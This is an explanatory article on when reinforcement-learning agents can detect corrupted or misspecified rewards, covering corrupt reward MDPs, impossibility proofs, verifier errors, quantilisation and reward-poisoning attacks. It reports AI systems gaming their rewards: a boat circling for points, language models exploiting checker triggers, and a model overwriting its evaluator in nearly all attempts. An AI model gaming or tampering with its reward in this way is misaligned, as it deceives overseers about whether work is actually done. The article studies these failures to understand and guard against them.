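# When Can an Agent Tell That Its Reward Is Wrong? Assumptions That Make Corrupted or Misspecified Rewards Detectable

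## True reward, observed reward and what counts as detecting a difference

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want done, but the agent receives only the number, which can be wrong. A sensor may fail, a scoring rule may leave something out, or the agent may find a way to alter its own score. Research on reward corruption studies what the agent, or the people training it, can learn about such errors and which assumptions they need to learn anything.

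OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

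Nothing in the training had malfunctioned. The points for targets were what DeepMind (2020) calls a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. These points had made circling the lagoon the best available strategy, so it was a success by the reward the agent received.

### The corrupt reward MDP

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates its parts with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. A transition function describes how the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses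 to choose its actions, such as "heat whenever the room is below 70". In a language model, the policy is the neural network.

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, split it in two. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function, as before. It also has a true reward function R, which gives each state s a number between 0 and 1 expressing what the designers want, and a corruption function C. The agent receives the observed reward O:

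O(s) = C(s, R(s))

C returns the true reward in states where nothing is wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 in that state whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, C raises the reward on the lagoon loop, where the true reward is 0, and leaves it unchanged on most of the course. Attaching rewards to states rather than actions loses little generality, because a state can include a record of the last action.

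The agent can base its choices on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed, but it never sees R or C. At most, it knows a class of CRMDPs that includes its own, and an assumption about corruption makes that class smaller.

An agent's performance is measured by true reward. The regret of a policy after t steps is the expected total true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy being judged, where the best policy is chosen with knowledge of which CRMDP the agent is in. If racing had a true reward of 1 per step and circling had 0, a thousand steps of circling in the lagoon would give a regret of 1,000, however many points the boat had scored. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst case over the whole class of CRMDPs, so doing well only when the observed rewards happen to be accurate doesn't count in an agent's favor.

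### Noise and corruption

Reinforcement learning copes with a noisy reward. If a sensor reads slightly high on one visit to a state and slightly low on the next, the average over many visits settles near the true value. Corruption is harder because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. The shower gives an observed reward of 1 on every visit, so averaging over more visits doesn't correct the error.

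*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors more precisely for automatic checks that mark a language model's answers right or wrong. An error is random if, given whether the answer is actually right, its probability does not depend on the question or the answer. Otherwise it is systematic, as when a check passes any answer that contains a certain word.

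A reward can remain usable despite frequent random errors. Suppose a check randomly passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. Wrong answers then earn 0.1 on average instead of 0, and right answers earn 0.8 instead of 1. Right answers still earn more, by a margin of 0.7, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that learning generally heads in the right direction while this margin is positive. In one of those studies, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. Tolerance varies a good deal, however, and a model of similar size from another family collapsed at 30%.

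Systematic errors have a different effect from random ones, because a policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but did not much change the final accuracy. When the checker passed every answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, kept their mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving because they had no more reward to gain. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number in its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this case fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly passed very few answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to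 the damage. From here on, "corruption" means only systematic differences between true and observed reward.

### Where corruption comes from

The corruption function records where the reward is wrong and by how much, but not why. Everitt and colleagues deliberately left out the causes so that a single description could cover problems that earlier work had mostly treated separately. The causes still matter, because an assumption that is reasonable for one may be untenable for another.

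A fault in the channel distorts a sound reward on its way to the agent. Examples are the short-circuit in the shower and a mathematics checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Such faults are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

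A misspecified reward reaches the agent uncorrupted but encodes the wrong goal. The boat's score was recorded exactly, so better sensors would not have helped. Even a proof checker has this weakness. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

The remaining cause is interference by the agent itself. In the extreme case, called wireheading, an agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. Language models that work with files and programs can sometimes access the program that grades them. In one study covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up exploiting it in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing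 Reward Hacking* that the border between interference and bad specification is blurred, because a better reward function could in principle rule out tampering if the state records its effects.

The error from a faulty sensor depends on where the agent is. If a robot's reward sensor goes wrong in the shower, someone in the kitchen can still tell the robot that the shower is worth nothing. But if the scoring rule for a race ignores the finishing line, the rule is wrong everywhere on the course, so consulting it from another position doesn't reveal the error.

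### Learned reward models and verifiers

Developers of language models rely on two main kinds of reward. The older is the learned reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score responses. Lambert sets out how it comes about. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, to give any response a single score. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

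probability that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

With a = 2 and b = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the judge picks A is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the chosen response. This is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The trained network then replaces the judge, and the policy learns to write responses that the network scores highly.

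Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference between scores counts. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Because the judges compare responses to one prompt at a time, their choices don't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. The formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of some underlying quality. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, and researchers can test whether people's choices fit it.

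A verifier is an automatic check whose result serves as the reward, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It may compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against unit tests, which are small checks with known correct results. Some verifiers are language models that compare a response with a reference answer. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rule-based verifier uses no preferences or fitted scores, and developers widely assumed it would be hard to game.

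Verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A wrong response that the verifier or reward model scores as right is an accepted error. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests tend to make accepted errors. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests.

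Both devices fit the CRMDP if we treat the prompt and response together as the state. In the standard set-up, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, with a single reward at the end, and does not affect the next prompt.

| | Boat race | Learned reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Situation in the game | Prompt and response | Prompt and response |
| True reward | Finishing time or place | Quality the designers want | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
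| Observed reward | Points for targets | The network's score | 1 if the check passes, otherwise 0 |
| Example of corruption | The lagoon loop | A high score for a poor response | An accepted error |

The CRMDP framework fits language models less closely than it appears to in the table. A learned reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so "observed equals true" can only mean that differences between scores match differences in true reward. Also, an agent in a small CRMDP can visit every state repeatedly, whereas a language model rarely writes the same long response twice. Anything learned about one response therefore has to generalize to similar ones.

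### When a wrong reward does harm

A wrong reward can still steer an agent well. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions, such as the true and observed rewards, hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking is a switch between two such policies that raises observed reward but lowers true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the observed reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true order. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two deterministic policies are ranked in opposite orders, so the error is harmless unless the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic gets 1 in observed reward and 1 in true reward, while always cleaning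 the kitchen, and the bedroom half the time, gets 0.5 observed and 1.5 true. They proved that if every randomised policy is available, any two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and so are hackable, unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

That standard is strict because it counts reversals that training might never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. It defines hacking as a case where the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

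Such reversals do occur in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in the earlier ones. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

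### Detection, identification and acting well

Moya and colleagues could report the 2.2% because they had the right answers, but an agent in training has only the 99.4%. It might hope to deal with the gap in three ways, some stronger than others, which discussions of reward errors often conflate.

Detection means establishing that some observed rewards are wrong, while identification means establishing which ones are wrong or what the true reward is. If two verifiers give opposite verdicts on the same answer, the disagreement shows that at least one has erred but not which, so it allows detection without identification. Moya and colleagues define the two separately for this reason. Their detection monitor raises a single alarm if any errors have been accepted, while their identification monitor must correctly label a particular accepted response. A boat that knew only that some of its points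 were worthless would not know whether the points it collected in the lagoon were among them.

An agent may be able to act well, meaning keep its regret low, without detecting that its reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which an agent gathers the states with high observed reward and settles in one of them at random. If one of a hundred such states is a shower that gives a robot falsely high reward, the robot avoids it 99 times in 100 without learning that anything is wrong with it. Moya and colleagues define a comparable goal for verifiers, called selective control, which requires errors that the verifier accepts to become rarer without making correct responses rarer. A training method could achieve this without labelling every error.

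Observed rewards alone do not guarantee that an agent can detect corruption, because accurate and corrupt rewards can produce the same record. The agent needs an assumption that rules out some of the possibilities, and the literature offers six main kinds. Sparsity limits how many states, labels or sources can be corrupt. Smoothness means that similar states have similar true rewards, so an isolated false peak stands out. With decoupled feedback, the agent learns about a state's reward while in a different state, where a fault tied to the first state cannot affect the feedback. Comparing several sources can reveal mistakes, provided the sources do not all make the same mistake on the same item. Trusted checks, such as audits or states known to be safe, supply the true reward in a limited number of cases. If the form of the error is known, such as a fixed rate of random flips or the Bradley-Terry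 pattern in human choices, the agent can correct for it or notice when the data do not fit.

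## Why reward data alone cannot reveal the error

A robot that receives a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen cannot tell from its observations whether those rewards are accurate or swapped. Everitt and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove a theorem about how well any agent can do. They call it a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results in optimisation showing that no method does well on every possible problem.

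### The mirror argument

The theorem concerns an agent that knows nothing about how its rewards may be corrupted. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the class of CRMDPs includes every true reward function and every corruption function on those values. For any starting state and any number of steps t, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

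The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. The mirror has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is reversed, so that the best states become the worst:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

Because the permitted values are evenly spaced, 1 − R(s) is always one of them. The mirror's corruption function undoes the reversal and then applies the original corruption:

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s)) = O(s), the same as in the original. Since a policy chooses actions based on what the agent has observed, it behaves identically in both worlds and visits any given state equally often in each.

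At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy expects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world and G⁻ in the mirror, then

G + G⁻ = t

Now let M be the highest expected total that any policy can earn in the original world, and m the lowest. The policy that earns the least there earns the most in the mirror, so the best total in the mirror is t − m. The policy we are judging has a regret of M − G in the original world and (t − m) − G⁻ in the mirror. Adding the two gives

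(M − G) + (t − m − G⁻) = M − m

The policy's regrets in the original world and its mirror add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. We choose as the original world the one in the class where M − m is largest. That difference is the highest regret any policy can have in any world, so our policy has at least half of that maximum in either the chosen world or its mirror.

Suppose the robot can choose at each step between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. Over 100 steps, three simple policies have the following regrets.

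| Policy | Both rewards accurate | Both rewards reversed | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shower | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always the kitchen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Any policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to 100, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 50. Tossing a coin achieves that limit while ignoring the rewards. Exploring for longer doesn't help, because everything the robot observes is the same in both worlds. The robot can't detect the error for the same reason, since it is equally likely to raise an alarm whether both rewards are right or both are wrong.

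The robot could instead assign probabilities to the possible worlds. If it considers each world exactly as likely as its mirror, every policy has an expected total true reward of t/2, so the robot has no reason to prefer one policy to another. If it considers one of the two worlds more likely, it must have done so from the start, because the observations fit both equally well.

### What a complete training record contains

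Training a language model produces much more data than a list of rewards. Moya and colleagues asked whether this additional data could expose errors that a verifier accepts. The record they consider contains the prompts, the responses, the verifier's verdicts, the policy's parameters at every stage, and the gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusts those parameters. The verifier stays the same throughout.

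Moya and colleagues assume that there are no false negatives, meaning that the verifier accepts (O = 1) every correct response (R = 1). A rejected response must therefore be wrong, but the verdicts are compatible with any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong.

Their detection result compares a case where every accepted response is correct with a case where some are wrong. Suppose the same model is trained once in each case, with the same random choices. Both runs start with the same policy, draw the same prompt, produce the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so they begin the next step with the same policy. By induction, their records match at every step.

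More logging therefore doesn't help, because the gradients and probabilities depend only on the policy and the verdicts, which are the same in both runs. When the random choices vary, the two records still have the same probability distribution, so a monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If it raises an alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors, it also raises one in 90% of runs without any.

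Similarly, correctness can improve or decline while the reward rises. In simple simulated tasks, Moya and colleagues varied the share of wrong responses among those the verifier accepted at the start of training. The reward rose in all three cases they compared. When the share was 10%, correctness improved too. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined throughout.

Suppose the developers learn from some other source that the verifier has accepted errors. They still can't tell which responses are wrong. For any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong, there is an opposite one:

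R′ = O − R

This leaves rejected responses at 0 and swaps right and wrong among the accepted ones. If the verifier accepts answers A and B to a question, A may be right and B wrong, or the reverse. The verifier has made an error in both cases, and the record is the same. A monitor that labels A as correct is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its probabilities of error in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one it does no better than a coin toss.

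The record also cannot guarantee selective control, which would make errors rarer without making correct responses rarer. Moya and colleagues consider a controller that uses the record to adjust each update. Suppose the policy gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 30% of the time and a rejected answer otherwise. The controller must make B rarer without making A rarer if A is correct, and the reverse if B is correct. The record is the same in both cases, so the controller makes the same adjustment, which can meet at most one of these requirements. This conflict exists from the first update, so no controller that uses only this record can guarantee success in both cases.

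A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This limits the damage, because the policy's probability of making an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, the limit is 0.1, so if the reference model makes accepted errors 5% of the time, the trained policy makes them at most 15% of the time. But the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. If the policy has come to favour correct answers more than the reference model does, the penalty pulls it back towards the errors.

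The limits don't depend on the assumption of no false negatives, which is unrealistic because many verifiers reject correct answers. Dropping the assumption only adds possible cases, so the indistinguishable pairs used in the proofs remain.

A more important qualification is that the record contains the responses themselves. In the digit-replacement experiment, anyone who knew the rules could read a response and see that it was wrong. The proofs still apply to the record alone because they allow every division of accepted responses into right and wrong, including those that count breaking the rules as correct. A monitor given the rules can exclude those divisions, but the rules come from outside the record.

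When programs are rewarded for passing tests, errors in the reward can stay hidden until someone brings in outside information. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short programming tasks that came with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes such tests passes them every time, so running them again never exposes it. To find the errors, Zhang needed a second collection of about 105 tests per task. For one model, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the second collection, and a review confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. The new tests were therefore informative, but failing them did not prove that a program was wrong.

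### The same problem with behaviour

If rewards are unreliable, an agent might try to learn what people want by inferring a reward function from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method that relies on behaviour alone can distinguish them.

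With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. A person's behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine all the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this result to work on economic choices in the 1990s. If the person plans well in a known environment, the ambiguity is fairly mild, because the same policy is optimal there under every reward function that fits the behaviour.

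Inferring rewards from behavior becomes much harder if people may plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and mistakes and turns R into a policy. Observers see only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, at least one planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore rewards and always produce the same policy.

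Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. Define the negative of a planner as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose what they like, or dislike tea and choose what they dislike. Both explanations predict the same order in every café, so watching the person in more places doesn't show which is true. The regret bound of Everitt and colleagues applies here too, so an agent that has only the person's behaviour as evidence cannot guarantee less than half the maximum regret.

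When too many explanations fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails as well. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Negating both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the negated explanation is about as simple as the original.

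They also argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than any reasonable one, such as that a person wants nothing and merely follows a fixed rule. Their support for this conjecture is mostly qualitative. A reasonable account of human motives is surely complicated, but it could still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The negation argument holds even if the conjecture is false.

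People also say and write what they want, but their statements are behaviour too, and an algorithm can explain them without taking them as true. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, nevertheless rejects the conclusion that preferences are unknowable. A few labelled examples of bias might let an algorithm interpret the rest of what people write. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them.

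### Are real corruptions arbitrary?

These results show only that an agent can't be sure of doing well in every world compatible with its data. They don't show how it will do in the world it is actually in. If its observed rewards are accurate, maximising them is the right policy. Accepted errors can also do little harm. In Zhang's main comparison, the weaker tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than models trained on the larger collection. Accepted errors also did not become more common over 400 training steps. Zhang draws no conclusion about larger models or longer training.

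One objection is that the proofs rely on far-fetched possibilities, such as a world in which every reward is exactly reversed. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) raise a similar, more general objection to older no-free-lunch theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. One of those theorems states that all learning methods are equally accurate on unseen examples when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. Almost all such labellings are patternless, whereas real data have a lot of structure. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks designed for images also learned from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. They argue that one method that favours simple patterns can succeed on a wide range of real problems.

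That argument is convincing for ordinary learning, where the training examples have correct labels. An agent with a corrupt reward has no examples of the true reward. A preference for simple patterns can help it predict the observed reward in a new state, but that doesn't help if the observed reward is wrong there too. The same preference also favours the hypothesis that there is no corruption, since that hypothesis needs no corruption function to explain the data. The robot could then dismiss the mirror world, but the boat in the lagoon would also wrongly conclude that points were the purpose of the race.

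Real errors do have structure, as the objection supposes, but knowing only that errors follow some pattern is not enough to predict their effect. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct sum. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, so nearly every answer earned full reward and learning stalled. An accepted range that was lopsided around the correct answer could make performance collapse completely, while a symmetrical range with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

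The claim that real corruptions are not arbitrary is thus an assumption, and it is incomplete until someone states which corruptions it excludes. To be useful, it must exclude enough of the worlds that look the same to the agent but in which it should act differently.

### Two ways out

One solution is to restrict the possible corruptions. Suppose that at most one of the robot's two rewards can be wrong. This rules out the mirror world, where both are wrong. The true rewards of the shower and the kitchen may be 1 and 0, both 0, or both 1, so the shower is at least as good as the kitchen in every case. The robot can stay there without regret, even though it can't tell whether either reward is wrong. But limiting the number of errors is not always enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents that reason from probabilities can still have nearly the maximum regret when only a few states are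 corrupt.

The other solution is to add another kind of data. If someone the robot can trust says that the shower is worth 0, the robot knows that its observed reward of 1 is wrong and that the kitchen is at least as good. Similarly, an audit that reveals whether an accepted response is correct rules out every way of labeling responses right or wrong that conflicts with the result.

Additional data helps only if the agent can assume something about how accurate the data is. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result also applies to agents that receive feedback about one state while in another. Without further assumptions, such an agent cannot distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are consistently corrupt. Similarly, two verifiers that share an error agree on the wrong answer.

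## When only a few rewards are wrong

One way to restrict corruption is to limit how many states it can affect. Everitt and colleagues divide the states into safe ones, where the observed reward is always the true reward, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. The safe states might be laboratory situations where the designers have checked the reward channel. The agent knows q and which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt. If q is 0, there is no corruption, and if q equals the number of states, the limit has no effect.

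The limit applies only to the number of corrupt states. A limit on the size of the errors would not be useful, because the observed reward can be high when the true reward is about 0, as with the shower and the lagoon. *Correlated Proxies* gives another example from a traffic simulator, where the observed reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

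### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues make the agent's task as easy as they can, then show that the agent may still fail. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. They also assume that high rewards are common. For any level x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the risky states have a reward below x, so at least half of them have a reward of 0.5 or more. This rules out worlds where the agent never finds the only good state because a corrupt reward of 0 hides it.

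An agent can reach any of ten risky states in one step. It observes a reward of 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2, and so on up to 1.0 in state 10, and it knows that at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward explores them all and settles in state 10, which is the right choice if every reward is accurate. But the same observations fit a world where the true reward is 1.0 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 10, and the other eight rewards are accurate. This world has only two corrupt states, and its true rewards still run from 0.1 to 1.0, so high rewards are as plentiful as before. Here the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9 per step. With n risky states, the same construction gives a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n, the worst possible in that class of worlds.

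An agent that knows about corruption and seeks true reward can fail just as badly. It starts with a probability for every permitted world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and then goes to the state with the highest expected true reward. If it is suspicious of perfect scores and prefers state 7, there is a permitted world where state 7 is worth 0.1 and state 1 is worth 1.0. If it prefers state 1, the rewards may all be accurate, in which case it again earns 0.1. The argument requires only that the agent ends up preferring a single state, which happens for almost any choice of starting probabilities.

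In this example, the trap requires two corrupt states. Lowering the true reward of state 10 alone would leave no state with a true reward above 0.9, which would violate the condition of plentiful rewards. An agent that knew that at most one state was corrupt could therefore safely stay in state 10.

If two of an agent's ten observed rewards are wrong, the eight accurate ones don't help it judge the other two, because each reward is the only evidence about its own state. Two bad readings would do much less damage if all ten measured the same thing. A vote among several observers of each state would help, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such observers.

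The result concerns the worst case. If corrupt states were scattered at random, the agent's favourite state would usually be sound (80% of the time with two corrupt states out of ten). But Everitt and colleagues point out that the shower and the lagoon were the agents' favourites because their rewards were corrupt. Looking for high rewards therefore also leads an agent to inflated ones.

### Choosing at random among the good states

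Under quantilisation, the agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward reaches some cut-off, so inflated rewards have less influence on where it settles. With a cut-off of 0.55 in the ten-state example, the agent picks among states 6 to 10. If state 10 is really worth 0.1, the agent's expected reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62, and its regret is 0.38 per step instead of 0.9.

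The general guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let e be the largest possible share of corrupt states, q/|S|, and c the cut-off. Because rewards are plentiful, at least a share 1 − c of all states reach the cut-off. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most e/(1 − c). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing, while every other state on the list is worth at least c. The expected true reward per step is then at least

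c × (1 − e/(1 − c))

A higher cut-off selects better states but also fewer of them, so that the corrupt ones make up more of the list. The best compromise is c = 1 − √e, which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Corrupt states | Cut-off | Chance of picking a corrupt state, at most | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.062 |
| 1% | 0.900 | 10% | 0.190 |
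| 10% | 0.684 | 31.6% | 0.532 |

If two of a thousand risky states are corrupt, an agent that settles on a single favourite state can have a regret of 0.999 per step, while a quantilising agent has a regret of at most 0.087. But because of the square root in the bound, the guarantee weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. When one state in ten is corrupt, the quantilising agent may lose more than half the available reward.

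The proof assumes that the observed rewards are plentiful, although corruption can also make good states look bad. The bound still holds if only the true rewards are plentiful, because each corruption that makes a good state look bad leaves one fewer that can make a bad state look good.

The agent must randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions, only one of which leads to a state with a correct reward of almost 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest observed reward and occasionally a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses each state half the time.

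This guarantee depends on all three conditions of the easy environment. The least realistic is the ability to stay put, since an agent such as a racing boat collects its reward by moving. Everitt and colleagues give a general version in which the agent chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. The agent would have to estimate the value of every policy, which they consider impractical, and the guarantee weakens as the agent spends more time travelling between rewarding states.

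A language model that answers one prompt at a time can produce any response directly, so movement between states is not a problem. High rewards are rare, however, because almost all possible strings of text are gibberish. Choosing at random therefore makes sense only among responses that an existing model is reasonably likely to write, so the share of that model's output that has corrupt rewards matters, rather than the share of all possible responses.

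### Limits on corruption over time

Research on bandits uses another limit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options and receives a noisy reward each time. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris et al., 2018) gives an adversary a budget, the total amount by which it may alter the rewards over the whole run. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) explains that a small amount of corruption can be enough to make standard methods discard the best option.

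Better methods limit the regret added by corruption to roughly the total amount of corruption. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) proves a regret bound of order √T + B for MDPs with few states, where T is the number of episodes and B is the total corruption. Some earlier bounds had B² in place of B. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 10,000 episodes and a total corruption of 50 is about 150 with B and 2,600 with B².

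Their algorithm doesn't need B as an input. It runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different level of corruption. If a learner designed for little corruption earns clearly less than one designed for more, the algorithm treats the lower level as too low and stops using that learner. This limited form of detection can work from observed rewards alone because bounded total corruption can't change long-run averages much.

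A permanent fault exceeds any such budget. For each episode, Wei and colleagues add to B the largest error anywhere in the environment, even if the agent never encounters it. The faulty shower adds the same amount every episode, so B grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes useless. Assuming few corrupt episodes is therefore different from assuming few corrupt states. Assuming few corrupt episodes suits an intermittent fault or an attacker with limited access, but not a badly specified reward, which is wrong in every episode.

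Altering even a few rewards can redirect an agent completely. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants an agent to learn a particular policy in a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. The attacker leaves the rewards for the desired policy alone and changes the others so that every departure from it looks worse. The agent soon stops departing, so the attacker rarely has to intervene.

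This attack fails where shared features make it impossible to make the alternatives look worse without also changing the reward for the desired policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive an optimisation problem whose solution shows which environments are vulnerable. In those environments, the total alteration grows more slowly than T. In the rest, misleading even a standard learning algorithm requires a total alteration that grows in proportion to T.

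The result is compatible with the regret bound of Wei and colleagues because the two papers count corruption differently. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count only the altered rewards that the agent receives, whereas B in Wei and colleagues' bound also includes those in places the agent has learned to avoid. A training record with few corrupt rewards may therefore come from an agent whose behavior corruption has already changed.

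### When wrong labels stand out

Sparsity helps much more when many observations bear on each unknown. If people make 10,000 comparisons among 100 responses, each response appears in 200 comparisons on average, and a single set of scores has to fit them all. A label that contradicts the rest therefore stands out, unlike the one false reward among ten separate states.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a method for training reward models. They add a correction δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each label. If the chosen response has score a and the rejected one has score b, then

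probability of the label = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + δ)))

For a sound label δ is 0, while a positive δ accounts for a choice that the scores make improbable. Training fits the scores and corrections together and charges a price λ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of correction, which keeps most of the corrections at zero. For given scores, the best correction is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (a − b))

With λ = 0.8, the logarithm is −1.39, so the method flags a label when the chosen response scores more than 1.39 below the rejected one. At that point the model gives the label a probability below 20%. If the chosen response scores 3 points lower, the label has a probability of 5% and δ is 1.61. The flagged label still affects the scores, but its influence falls from 0.95 to 0.80, out of a maximum of 1.

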